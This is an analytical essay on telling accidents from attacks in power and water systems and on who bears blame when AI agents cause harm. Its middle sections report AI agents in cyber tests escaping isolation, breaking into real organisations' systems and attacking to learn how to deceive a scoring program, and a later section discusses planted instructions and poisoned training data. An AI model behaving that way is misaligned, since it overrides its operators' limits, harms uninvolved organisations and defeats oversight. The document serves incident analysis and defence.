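Intention depends on what the agent believes. Both papers discuss a man who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Similarly, an AI agent controlling a power grid cannot intend to disconnect a hospital that is missing from its map.

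### A hospital disconnected as a means, and as a side effect

An agent might have to keep a grid's frequency on target. It would score 100 for success and 0 for failure, minus 1 for each circuit breaker it opens.

Suppose first that the grid is 6 MW short and a hospital draws 6 MW. The agent opens the hospital's breaker and scores 99. If the hospital's demand had been certain to disappear anyway, the agent could have done nothing and scored 100. It therefore disconnected the hospital intentionally, as a means of ending the shortage.

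Now suppose the grid is 30 MW short. The agent opens the breaker on a line that supplies a steelworks drawing 30 MW and a hospital drawing 1 MW. If the hospital had been certain to lose its supply anyway, the grid would still have been 29 MW short, and the agent would still have opened the breaker to score 99. It intended to disconnect the steelworks, but the hospital's loss of supply was a side effect.

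The agent does not intend to harm the patients in either case, because it would open the breaker whether or not they suffered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same pattern in a variant of the trolley problem, where hitting one man is the only way to stop a runaway trolley before it kills five others. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model represents the collision and the man's death as separate events, but intends the death as well if the model represents them as one. The single-event model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision.

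A hospital with its own generators can be disconnected from the grid without losing power, so it makes sense to treat the disconnection and the harm separately. The two are much harder to separate for a patient at home who depends on a ventilator with no battery. An investigator's description of the event can therefore change the answer, and a company accused of harm has a reason to prefer the description that separates the two. Neither description excuses the designers of the score, because they gave the hospital no weight.

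Engineers could test the agent's intention by repeating the event in a simulator with the hospital already disconnected. If the agent then leaves the breaker closed, this suggests that it had disconnected the hospital as a means. Ward and colleagues apply this kind of test to a program trained to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

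The test is less reliable for language models. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the extra sentence may only have made the model recognise what the text was about, or strengthened the effect of its training to avoid harm. Likewise, if an engineer told a grid agent that a hospital had already lost power, the agent might become more cautious, and the engineer might mistake this for evidence that it had intended to cut the hospital's power.

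### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the dangerous actions.

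METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

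Many of these agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a shortcut to the answers, but they expected a scoring program to check the records of their work and reject answers found that way. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could deceive it. In fact, the program did not check those records. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, so they gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face.

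METR had an AI system classify the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
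| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and a model's written reasoning is evidence, but not proof, of why it acts. OpenAI puts more emphasis than METR on the search for solutions. But in both accounts the agents broke into Hugging Face as a means to an end, so by the formal definition they intended to break in. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. One agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized", but continued to reason about its goal.

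The behaviour of one leading agent fits this reading. It sought a link to Hugging Face's systems that would let it replace its impossible task with an easier one. When other agents found no such link, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as the definition would predict if the attack no longer served its purpose. But its run ended soon afterwards, so it may have used up its computing budget instead.

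The agents did not appear to be trying to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, like the harm to the hospital's patients.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have internet access because of a misunderstanding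 with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

| Model | Conclusion in its written reasoning | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs, one organisation) | The target was real | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | The action would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model (one run) | The targets were simulated; later, that one was real | Stopped |

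Mythos 5 resembles the man who ran over his uncle. It aimed to break into a system but treated the system as imaginary, so it did not intend to harm a real company. Anthropic still says the model went further than it should have, whatever it believed.

Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse on these grounds. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, since only the most recent one stopped, but three unplanned incidents with different targets are not enough to show this.

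Neither company reports that its agents reached a system that controls power or water. Leo Simonovich argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should still treat the incidents as near misses. He has a commercial interest in the warning because he heads the industrial security business of Siemens Energy, which supplies the energy industry. He also calls the attacks "side effects" of attempts to reach another goal, but under the formal definition the break-ins would be means to that goal.

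The tests differed from ordinary work at a utility because the models had been told to attack something, but other conditions of the tests could arise in that work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and some took greater risks the longer they worked. A utility could create similar pressure by telling an agent to hold a frequency target during a shortage too large for the agent to correct.

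### Malfunction, a third category or negligence?

The simplest classification treats such harm as a malfunction, and therefore as an accident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. An AI system generated the entry's text, which does not represent the OECD's official view. Anthropic likewise considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. This view is plausible for Mythos 5, because correct information about the internet connection might have prevented the harm.

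The classification fits OpenAI's agents less well, because they searched for a way into Hugging Face rather than getting in through a random malfunction. A search can find gaps that a random fault would probably miss. Suppose a barrier blocks all but one of 10,000 possible routes. A fault that takes one route at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, while an agent that tries 500 different routes has a 5 per cent chance. Twenty agents that divide the routes among themselves, trying 500 each, are certain to find the gap, and the one that finds it can tell the others. An engineer who based a risk estimate on random malfunctions would therefore badly underestimate the risk from these agents.

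Harm caused by an AI system's own actions could form a third category, beside accident and misuse. The title of Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) already combines two of the usual labels, "accidental" and "attack". OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The MIT risk repository also allows a risk to be classified as intentionally caused by an AI system.

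With a separate category, investigators would have to ask what the agent was trying to achieve, as they would with a human attacker, and then how its training had produced that aim. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to ask both questions, ideally with independent researchers. OpenAI's own inquiry found that complex cheating had become more common during one training run and that training had then reinforced it, which a search for a faulty part or an intruder would not have revealed.

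The main danger of a third category is that it lets companies blame the agent. Calling the harm negligence directs attention to the people who deployed the agent. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. The tests restarted two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

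Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to weigh such failures. Their degree of blameworthiness compares what someone did with an alternative, and makes an allowance for the alternative's extra cost:

blame = (p₁ − p₂) × (N − c) / N

Here p₁ is the probability of harm from what the person did, p₂ is the probability with the alternative, and c is the alternative's extra cost. N is a number larger than any cost, and a larger N gives cost less weight. Suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a break-in, and checking the isolation thoroughly would reduce this to 1 per cent. With c at 10 and N at 100, the degree of blame for skipping the check is 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.08. If earlier escapes had raised p₁ to 50 per cent, the degree of blame would be about 0.44.

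Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that a doctor who never reads a warning about a drug should be judged by the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading it, rather than those the doctor actually believed. By that standard, what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May counts against the company even if its leaders had not heard about it. The same applies to Anthropic, which says that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran.

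In the companies' defence, warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. Developers also have a reason to test models without the usual safeguards, which is to measure what the models themselves can do. Anthropic points out that such tests are safe only if they are properly contained. A containment failure is not automatically negligent, but it is now harder to excuse one by saying that nobody expected agents to escape. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the two disclosures do not establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A utility that now gives an agent wide access to its network does so after a warning that OpenAI did not have in May.

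Negligence can apply alongside either of the other two classifications, because it describes people's conduct, while they describe the agent's behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face fits the third category best, and there is also substantial evidence that people were careless. The Mythos 5 incident is closer to a malfunction, and the test was set up carelessly. The Opus 4.7 incident falls between a malfunction and the third category, because the model recognised that its target was real and continued. A third category is useful for such cases as long as investigators still ask what the agent's owners should have known.

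### A state that loses control of its own agent

In Paul Nakasone's scenario, a state deliberately breaks into a water system but loses control of its AI agent there, causing an outage it did not intend. Axios reports that hackers linked to the Chinese government have already gained access to critical American systems, so the break-in needs no new technology.

The agent might cause the outage by mistake or as a means of completing its task. If its task was to stay hidden, for example, it might shut down a monitoring computer that the pumps also depend on. The state did not aim at the outage in either case, but it was probably reckless if it knew the agent might act this way.

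The more widely a state uses such agents, the less plausibly it can blame an outage on bad luck. Like the vendor that trims a safety margin at thousands of sites, a state with agents in hundreds of utilities can be almost certain that one agent will eventually cause an outage, even if any given agent is unlikely to.

The state might not know that its agent was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to it until 20 July. Willison recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and found that Hugging Face had already done so. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

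OpenAI could then admit what had happened. To explain that it had not wanted the outage, a state would have to admit breaking into the utility, and the victim might not believe it. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, also worries about AI systems that both carry out attacks and detect them. Officials who rely on such a system's findings could become too confident that an outage was deliberate and retaliate for something no government had ordered.

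## Telling an accident from an attack after the event

A fault and an attack can both leave a utility with dry pipes or dark screens. Engineers need to know the cause to repair the right thing, and an insurer may need to know it before paying. Investigators can start from how often each cause produces large outages. They cannot settle a case from those frequencies, but they can use them to judge how strong the evidence from the site has to be.

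### How often large outages are malicious

The clearest official series of incident data covers telecommunications, not power or water. Operators in the European Union must report significant incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents in 2024 and 1,930 since 2012. It measures harm in user hours, the number of people who lost service multiplied by the hours they went without it.

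| Cause | Share of incidents, 2012–2024 | Share of incidents, 2024 | Share of user hours lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 65% | 60% | 31% |
| Human error | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 10% | 13% | 35% |
| Malicious action | 6% | 8% | 11% |

Few of the malicious incidents involved breaking into control software. In 2024, arson, cable cutting and cable theft accounted for nearly all of the 184 million user hours lost to malicious acts. Over the 13 years, nearly half of the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which swamp a system with traffic. Only 2 per cent of the malicious incidents, or about two of the 1,930 incidents of all kinds, exploited a software vulnerability, though ENISA classes another 28 per cent of the malicious incidents as "other".

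Each cause's share of the hours lost varies widely from year to year, because a few very large incidents can dominate a year's total. Natural phenomena caused half of the hours lost in 2018, according to ENISA's *Annual Report Telecom Security Incidents 2018* (2019). ENISA attributes 90 per cent of the hours lost in 2021 to human error, while system failures caused 88 per cent in 2023. Faulty software changes, which can count as either human error or system failure, led to more lost hours than any other technical cause in both 2023 and 2024.

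American data on electricity are harder to divide by cause. Utilities must report any disturbance above set thresholds, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (DOE-417)* explains. *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417* counts 26 criteria. A company that meets any one of them must report within hours, when it may not yet know the cause. Some criteria describe causes and others only effects. The U.S. Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019) records that a control centre in New Hampshire lost monitoring or control for more than two hours one January evening. It classes the event as "System Operations", which fits a fault and an intrusion equally well. The entry for an incident in Michigan two days later identifies a physical attack on equipment but lists the number of customers affected as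 "Unknown".

Mabee, an independent critic of US grid regulation, reviewed the public reports since 2010 and could not identify a cause in 763 of 3,267 cases, or 23 per cent. *Power cuts*, a tally by the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, attributes 40 per cent of American power cuts over the past decade to weather, 25 per cent to failures of the grid itself, and 35 per cent to "physical incidents, vandalism or sabotage". The last group mixes accidents with attacks, so it does not show what share of power cuts were deliberate. The median sabotage event in the tally affects only 2,000 customers.

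Weather's share is even larger when outages are measured by hours lost. American customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and major weather events accounted for about 80 per cent of that time, according to T&D World's *U.S. Power Outages Nearly Double in 2024, Driven by Major Weather Events* (2025).

Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer, thinks the official records hide many computer-related failures. In Control Global's *Utility/DOE data indicates sophisticated hackers have compromised US electric control centers*, he counts 37 cyberattacks in the Department of Energy's reports, and 150 cases since June 2018 in which a control centre lost monitoring or control for at least half an hour. Weiss calls every such loss a cyber incident, whether or not anyone intended it. That definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants to prevent such losses, but 150 losses of unknown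 origin are not evidence that hackers caused any of them.

### Why past shares mislead about severe attacks

A change in reporting rules can look like a change in how often attacks happen. In ENISA's 2025 data across many sectors, malicious actions suddenly overtook malfunctions. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, suspects that new EU reporting rules are partly responsible. In Austria's data, malicious actions account for a much higher share of voluntary reports than of mandatory ones, so a country that encourages voluntary reports will appear to suffer more attacks. Lendl concludes that the figures are not yet fit for decision-making.

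Severe attacks are also too rare for analysts to learn much about them from the record. The National Academies' *The Many Causes of Grid Failure* notes that few large, long outages of any kind have occurred in the United States. A 13-year series with no attack of a given severity is still consistent with one about every four years, by the same 3/T rule that applies to a controller's clean test record.

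Even that calculation assumes a constant rate, which attacks do not have. Unlike a storm, an attacker can wait until a grid has little reserve or two countries are at war. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, reports disruptive elements in over 69 per cent of the operations attributed to Russian actors, up from 55 per cent. It also describes a severe attack on the Polish grid that defenders stopped before it had any "statistical impact". A table of outages leaves out such an attack, although the attack is better evidence of what attackers will try next than many cut cables are.

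Finally, these figures are supposed to help investigators tell accidents from attacks, but investigators had to make that same judgement to produce them. If they mistake an attack for a worn part, they record it as an equipment failure. For waterworks, investigators long had hardly any records to consult. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no comprehensive public compilation of such incidents existed.

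### From a general share to the odds in one case

Bayes' rule combines the general share with evidence from the site:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if attack) / P(evidence if accident)

If 5 per cent of comparable outages are malicious, the odds of an attack before any evidence are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Investigators then find that an unfamiliar remote login occurred shortly before the failure, and judge this four times as likely in an attack as in an accident. The odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17 per cent.

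Counting outages gives the same answer. Of 1,000 outages, 50 are attacks and 950 are accidents. If such a login precedes 80 per cent of the attacks and 20 per cent of the accidents, it precedes 40 attacks and 190 accidents. Only 40 of those 230 outages are attacks.

If the starting probability of an attack is 5 per cent, the evidence must be 19 times as likely under an attack as under an accident to raise it to 50 per cent, and 361 times as likely to raise it to 95 per cent. Several modest clues can together be that strong if they are independent. Three clues that are each four times as likely under an attack multiply the odds by 64, which raises the probability to 77 per cent. But a strange login and the foreign address it came from are one clue, and an investigator who counts them as two will be too confident.

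The answer also depends on which outages count as comparable. For judging whether somebody hacked the control software, a better starting share may be 0.1 per cent, the proportion of European telecom incidents that exploited a vulnerability. The same login then raises the probability to only about 0.4 per cent. If every malicious incident that ENISA files under "other" was also a hack, the starting share is 1.8 per cent and the result is about 7 per cent. During a war with a state known to attack utilities, an investigator might start from 30 per cent and arrive at 63 per cent.

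Investigators can therefore give their result for several starting shares instead of defending one. They can also act before they are sure. A 17 per cent chance is far too low to justify accusing a government, but high enough to justify copying a computer's memory before a restart erases it.

### Maroochy, 2000: sabotage that looked like a bad installation

In early 2000 the new control system for the sewers of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped when they should have run, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. Because the system was newly installed, the council suspected the installer, Hunter Watertech. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss quote the council engineer's later remark that it was at first easier to blame installation errors. That was a sensible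 first guess, because sabotage is rare.

Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. The system kept no log, so the engineers could see little of what was happening, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). In February they installed a program that recorded all traffic on the radio network linking the 142 pumping stations. Settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself.

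The corrupting messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, so one of the company's engineers, a Mr Yager, inspected it. He found it working properly with no sign of tampering, and changed its identification number to 3 so that any later message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he exchanged messages with the false station and briefly blocked it, until the intruder switched to another number. By then, nearly two months after the first faults, the engineers knew that a person was causing them.

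They knew by then that someone was attacking the system, but not who, and ten days later about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed. On 23 April police stopped the car of Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech, resigned, and then failed to get a job with the council. In the car they found a radio, a laptop and one of the company's station computers, which was set to identify itself as station 4, the identity the intruder had used that evening. The laptop's start-up and shut-down times matched the times of the attacks in Yager's log.

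Boden argued at his trial that a malfunction or a council employee could have produced the messages, pointing to identical ones that had come from two other addresses on the same day. Engineers testified that these came from maintenance staff trying to repair the damage, so the repair had left traces that resembled the attack. Abrams and Weiss also count it as evidence that the problems stopped when Boden was arrested. But Idaho National Laboratory reports that faults did not return to normal levels until October because the damage had compounded, so the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. The main evidence against him was the log and the equipment in the car. Queensland Judgments (2002) records that the court found Boden guilty of 26 counts of using a restricted computer with intent to cause damage, among other offences, and sentenced him to two years in prison.

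### Illinois, 2011, and Oldsmar, 2021: reported attacks that fell apart

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. Someone checking the control system's records found that a user had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. Within days, a state intelligence centre circulated a report that foreign hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump. Weiss, who had co-written the Maroochy study, made the report public, and newspapers described it as the first foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

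The login was real, but it belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He was on a family holiday in Russia that June when the district asked him to look at some data, and he connected from there. His username was next to the Russian address in the log. Federal investigators settled the matter by asking him. They found no evidence of an intrusion; the pump had simply failed.

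The state's analysts had overlooked how often contractors log in from abroad when nothing is wrong. They searched the records because the pump had failed, and in five months of entries they were likely to find something odd. If they had checked the records of a hundred districts with working pumps, they might have found such logins there too.

The case of Oldsmar, Florida, is harder because nobody has settled whether it was an accident or an attack. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the town's water treatment plant reported that the cursor on his screen was moving by itself. The setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that utilities add in small doses to reduce acidity, went from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He changed it back at once, and no harm resulted. The plant had remote-access software, so an intruder was a natural explanation, and three days later the county sheriff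 announced at a press conference that there had been an intrusion. That summer TechTarget's *Gartner* listed the "remote tampering" at Oldsmar and the Colonial Pipeline attack as examples of the danger to operational technology (OT).

Two years later the town's former manager called the event a non-event and said that the operator had probably made the change himself. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. Neither statement proves an accident, because investigators may fail to confirm an attack when the records are poor as well as when there was no attack. The number entered, 11,100, looks like a slip at the keyboard because it is "100" with "11" typed in front, but an intruder in a hurry could have typed it just as easily. Investigators could have settled the question quickly with a log that showed whether the change came from the plant's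 own mouse and keyboard or from a remote session.

### A Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017: the attack that tripped the safety system

Attackers gained access to a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system, which works separately from the main controls. In June 2017, part of that system shut down a section of the plant. Staff and the equipment's maker looked for a fault, and the plant restarted. In August, several safety controllers tripped at once, and this time investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' programs.

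People had been misled because the safety system worked as designed, and when such a system shuts a plant down for no visible reason, the cause is normally a bad sensor or circuit board. A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. Their code failed an internal check between the controllers' redundant processors, so the controllers moved the plant to a safe state. The second shutdown gave investigators a reason to examine the engineering computer the code had come from. In 2022 the US Department of Justice made public charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute, who has not stood trial.

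If the code had worked, the controllers would have kept running with altered logic and no alarm. A later gas release or explosion might have looked like a plant accident in which the safety system happened to fail. This is the main reason to be cautious about the low share of attacks in historical records, since the most skilful attacks may have been recorded as faults.

### What AI changes for investigators

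All four cases involved ordinary programs, which do the same thing each time they receive the same commands. An investigator could compare a program with its original copy and find any change. A learned model may take a harmful action without having been altered, so there may be no change to find. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* includes a forecast that attackers will manipulate the data and context an autonomous system receives, so that it does harm while "acting exactly as designed".

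| What investigators see | Accidental explanation | Hostile explanation | Records that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gradually misses more worn pumps | The pumps have changed since its training | Someone falsified its training data | Dated copies of the data, with the author of each change |
| An AI agent ignores an alarm | The model made an error | A document it read contained a planted instruction | Everything the model read, with the origin of each document |
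| A controller leaves pumps off while a reservoir empties | A poorly chosen reward or a stuck gauge | False level readings | Readings stored at the sensor itself, and independent flow data |
| A valve receives a dangerous command | An operator's slip | An intruder with a stolen password | The account, the device, and whether the session was local or remote |

Poisoned training data can look like ordinary model drift because both make a model less reliable without any fault in its code. To tell them apart, an investigator can compare the training records with repair invoices. If the invoices list 20 bearings as failing and the training data list the same 20 as healthy, the data are wrong. If the two agree but the pumps now in use are a newer type, drift is the better explanation. Wrong labels do not prove malice, since a clerk could also mislabel 20 records by mistake, so the investigator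 would need to know whether one account changed them all in a single night.

If engineers suspect that a planted instruction misled an AI agent, they can rerun the model with and without the suspect text. If the agent ignores an alarm in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in one of 20 without it, the text was probably the cause. But whoever wrote it may have meant no harm. A maintenance note that reads "ignore alarm 7 until Friday" could be an attacker's trick or an honest message that someone forgot to delete. Investigators can learn more about intent from the note's author and date than from its wording.

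In such replays, a language model with built-in randomness may not repeat what it did. If it makes a certain error in 1 per cent of runs, 100 replays have a 37 per cent chance of missing the error, and engineers need about 300 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Failure to reproduce the error therefore does not prove that someone interfered. The utility also needs the exact version of the model, its settings and the replies the model received from other software. If the utility rents the model and the developer has since replaced it, a replay tests the replacement instead.

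The engineer in charge of Maroochy's sewers concluded that control systems must record every command and every access to a device, especially from remote sites. Gartner (2021), a research and advisory company, adds that logs need fixed retention times and protection against tampering. An intruder or an AI system with access to its own log could alter it, so the utility has to keep a copy where neither can reach it. Storage space for plant data is seldom a problem. A utility that saves 50,000 readings a second at eight bytes each produces about 12.6 terabytes a year, which fits on one or two hard drives.

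Getting access to records may be harder than ensuring they are kept. Baidu presumably holds data on its robotaxis' stoppage in Wuhan, but outsiders still do not know the cause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR access to its agents' records, and METR could reconstruct much of what the agents were trying to do. A utility that buys an AI controller can require such access in the contract, before an incident gives either side a reason to withhold records.

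### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown by 2028

Gartner (2026) expects a wrongly configured AI system to shut down essential national infrastructure in at least one G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster says the next great failure may come from a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, rather than from hackers or natural disasters. In Gartner's example, a model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner sells advice on the risks it describes, and its press release gives no probability or method.

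Part of the mechanism is plausible. ENISA's figures show that faulty software changes already cause very large outages, and the 2024 CrowdStrike update spread one bad file to millions of computers. The claim that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time is weaker. In the best-documented cases, AI on large grids forecasts or advises, and older automation does the balancing.

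An article in CybersecAsia objects that vendors can easily amplify a prediction that has no transparent method, and that infrastructure failures rarely originate from AI errors alone. It sees a greater risk in how companies deploy and monitor AI, for instance in automated accounts that have more privileges than they need. The critics have interests too, since the article quotes the heads of two security companies. One of them, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, concedes that a single misconfiguration can cascade if those accounts are poorly governed, which is close to what Gartner fears. Briefly's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own*, a summary of a Computerworld article, reports that some consultants even expect a shutdown before 2028, but it offers no more of a method than Gartner does.

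The G20 has 19 member countries besides the European and African Unions, which makes 38 country-years over the forecast's two years. For an even chance of at least one such shutdown in that time, the yearly risk in each country would have to be roughly 1.8 per cent, or one shutdown every 55 years. That rate is not absurd for a technology that operators were introducing everywhere, but nobody has data to support it, and the risk must be much lower where AI only makes forecasts.

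Gartner's past forecasts give little reason to trust its predictions. In a 2021 release that also quoted Voster, Gartner predicted that by 2025 attackers would have used OT to harm or kill people. Whether that came true depends on what counts as harm. Hackers cut off heating to about 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in freezing weather in January 2024, but no death is publicly known to have resulted from such an attack. Gartner also predicted in the release that fatal attacks would cost more than $50 billion by 2023, but recorded costs are nowhere near that figure.

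No publicly known event had fulfilled the newer forecast by early October 2026. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan involved AI in G20 countries, but each blocked streets in only one city, and the San Francisco stoppage began with a fire. Official investigators blamed voltage control, not AI, for the Iberian blackout, which happened before the forecast. If a wrong setting in an AI controller does cause a national grid to fail in 2027, investigators will still have to establish whether an engineer or an intruder entered it.

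## Engineering against accidents and against attackers

Engineers have to protect a pumping station without knowing whether the next wrong setting will come from a colleague or an intruder. Safety and security engineers share this work but reason differently. A safety engineer can estimate how often a gauge sticks and use that rate to calculate the risk, while a security engineer has to plan for an attacker who chooses which faults occur and adapts when the utility changes its defences.

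### One pumping station, two trees

In a hypothetical water system, an AI controller starts and stops the pumps that fill a reservoir serving 20,000 people, based on the reservoir's level, the price of electricity and a demand forecast. If the level falls to one metre, a backup controller with a single fixed rule starts the pumps, and an alarm alerts an operator. The reservoir runs dry only if the AI controller leaves the pumps off, the backup fails and the operator does not act.

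A fault tree starts from a loss and branches down to the faults that could cause it. Analysts add the faults' rates where any one fault is enough, and multiply them where several have to coincide. An attack tree has the same shape, but its branches are actions an attacker could take, each with a measure of effort such as days of work. Where any one action is enough, the attacker chooses the one that takes the least effort. Where several are necessary, analysts add up the effort for each. The figures in the table are invented.

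| What has to go wrong | Fault tree | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controller leaves the pumps off at a low level | Gauge stuck high (0.05 a year) or bad action by the policy (0.15 a year): 0.2 a year | Falsify the level reading (5 days) or corrupt the training data (60 days): 5 days |
| The backup does not start the pumps | Fails when needed: 1 in 100 | Change its starting level (2 days) or cut its cable (10 days): 2 days |
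| The operator does not act | Misses the alarm: 1 in 10 | Suppress the alarm (1 day) or bury it among false ones (3 days): 1 day |
| All three | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years | 8 days, plus 12 to steal the one password that opens all three devices: 20 days |

The multiplication in the fault tree assumes that the three faults are independent. Common causes weaken that assumption even for accidents, and it fails for an attacker, who can cause all three faults on the same evening and choose a hot one, when the reservoir empties fastest. Even one successful attack every 200 years would make deliberate shortages 25 times as frequent as accidental ones.

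The attacker also adapts. If the utility protects the level signal so that falsifying it takes 100 days instead of 5, the attacker can corrupt the training data and complete the whole attack in 75 days, rather than the 115 it would take if they still falsified the signal. But if the utility buys a gauge that sticks half as often, the first row of the fault tree falls from 0.2 to 0.175 a year and stays there, because other faults do not become more frequent in response. Separate passwords for the three devices, at 12 days each, would lengthen the original attack from 20 days to 44, but would not lower the failure rates calculated in the fault tree.

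One weakness of attack trees is that they rely on guesses about how much effort attackers would need, and these guesses go out of date. An attacker with a better AI model might need 5 days instead of 20, even if nothing at the station has changed.

Standards still keep the two disciplines largely apart. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, and the draft requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards. It sets no other requirements on malicious action and refers engineers to separate security standards.

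### Starting from the loss

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Young argue that one analysis should serve both safety and security. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, including intentional events, so her term is broader than "accidental harm". She also treats hazards and vulnerabilities as the same thing, a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions.

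Leveson and Young reason that investigators may never establish what someone intended, and that a utility controls its own design but has little control over who wishes it harm. It should therefore start with the few losses it cannot accept rather than a long list of possible attackers. Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, likewise call the security of such systems "first and foremost a safety problem", and complain that defences designed around threats often come too late.

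This argument leads to Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. STPA-Sec extends the method to security. At the pumping station, the analysts would first list the losses: people without water, people drinking unsafe water, and a burst main. They would then name the hazards that lead to these losses, such as a reservoir level below one metre or more pressure than the main can bear.

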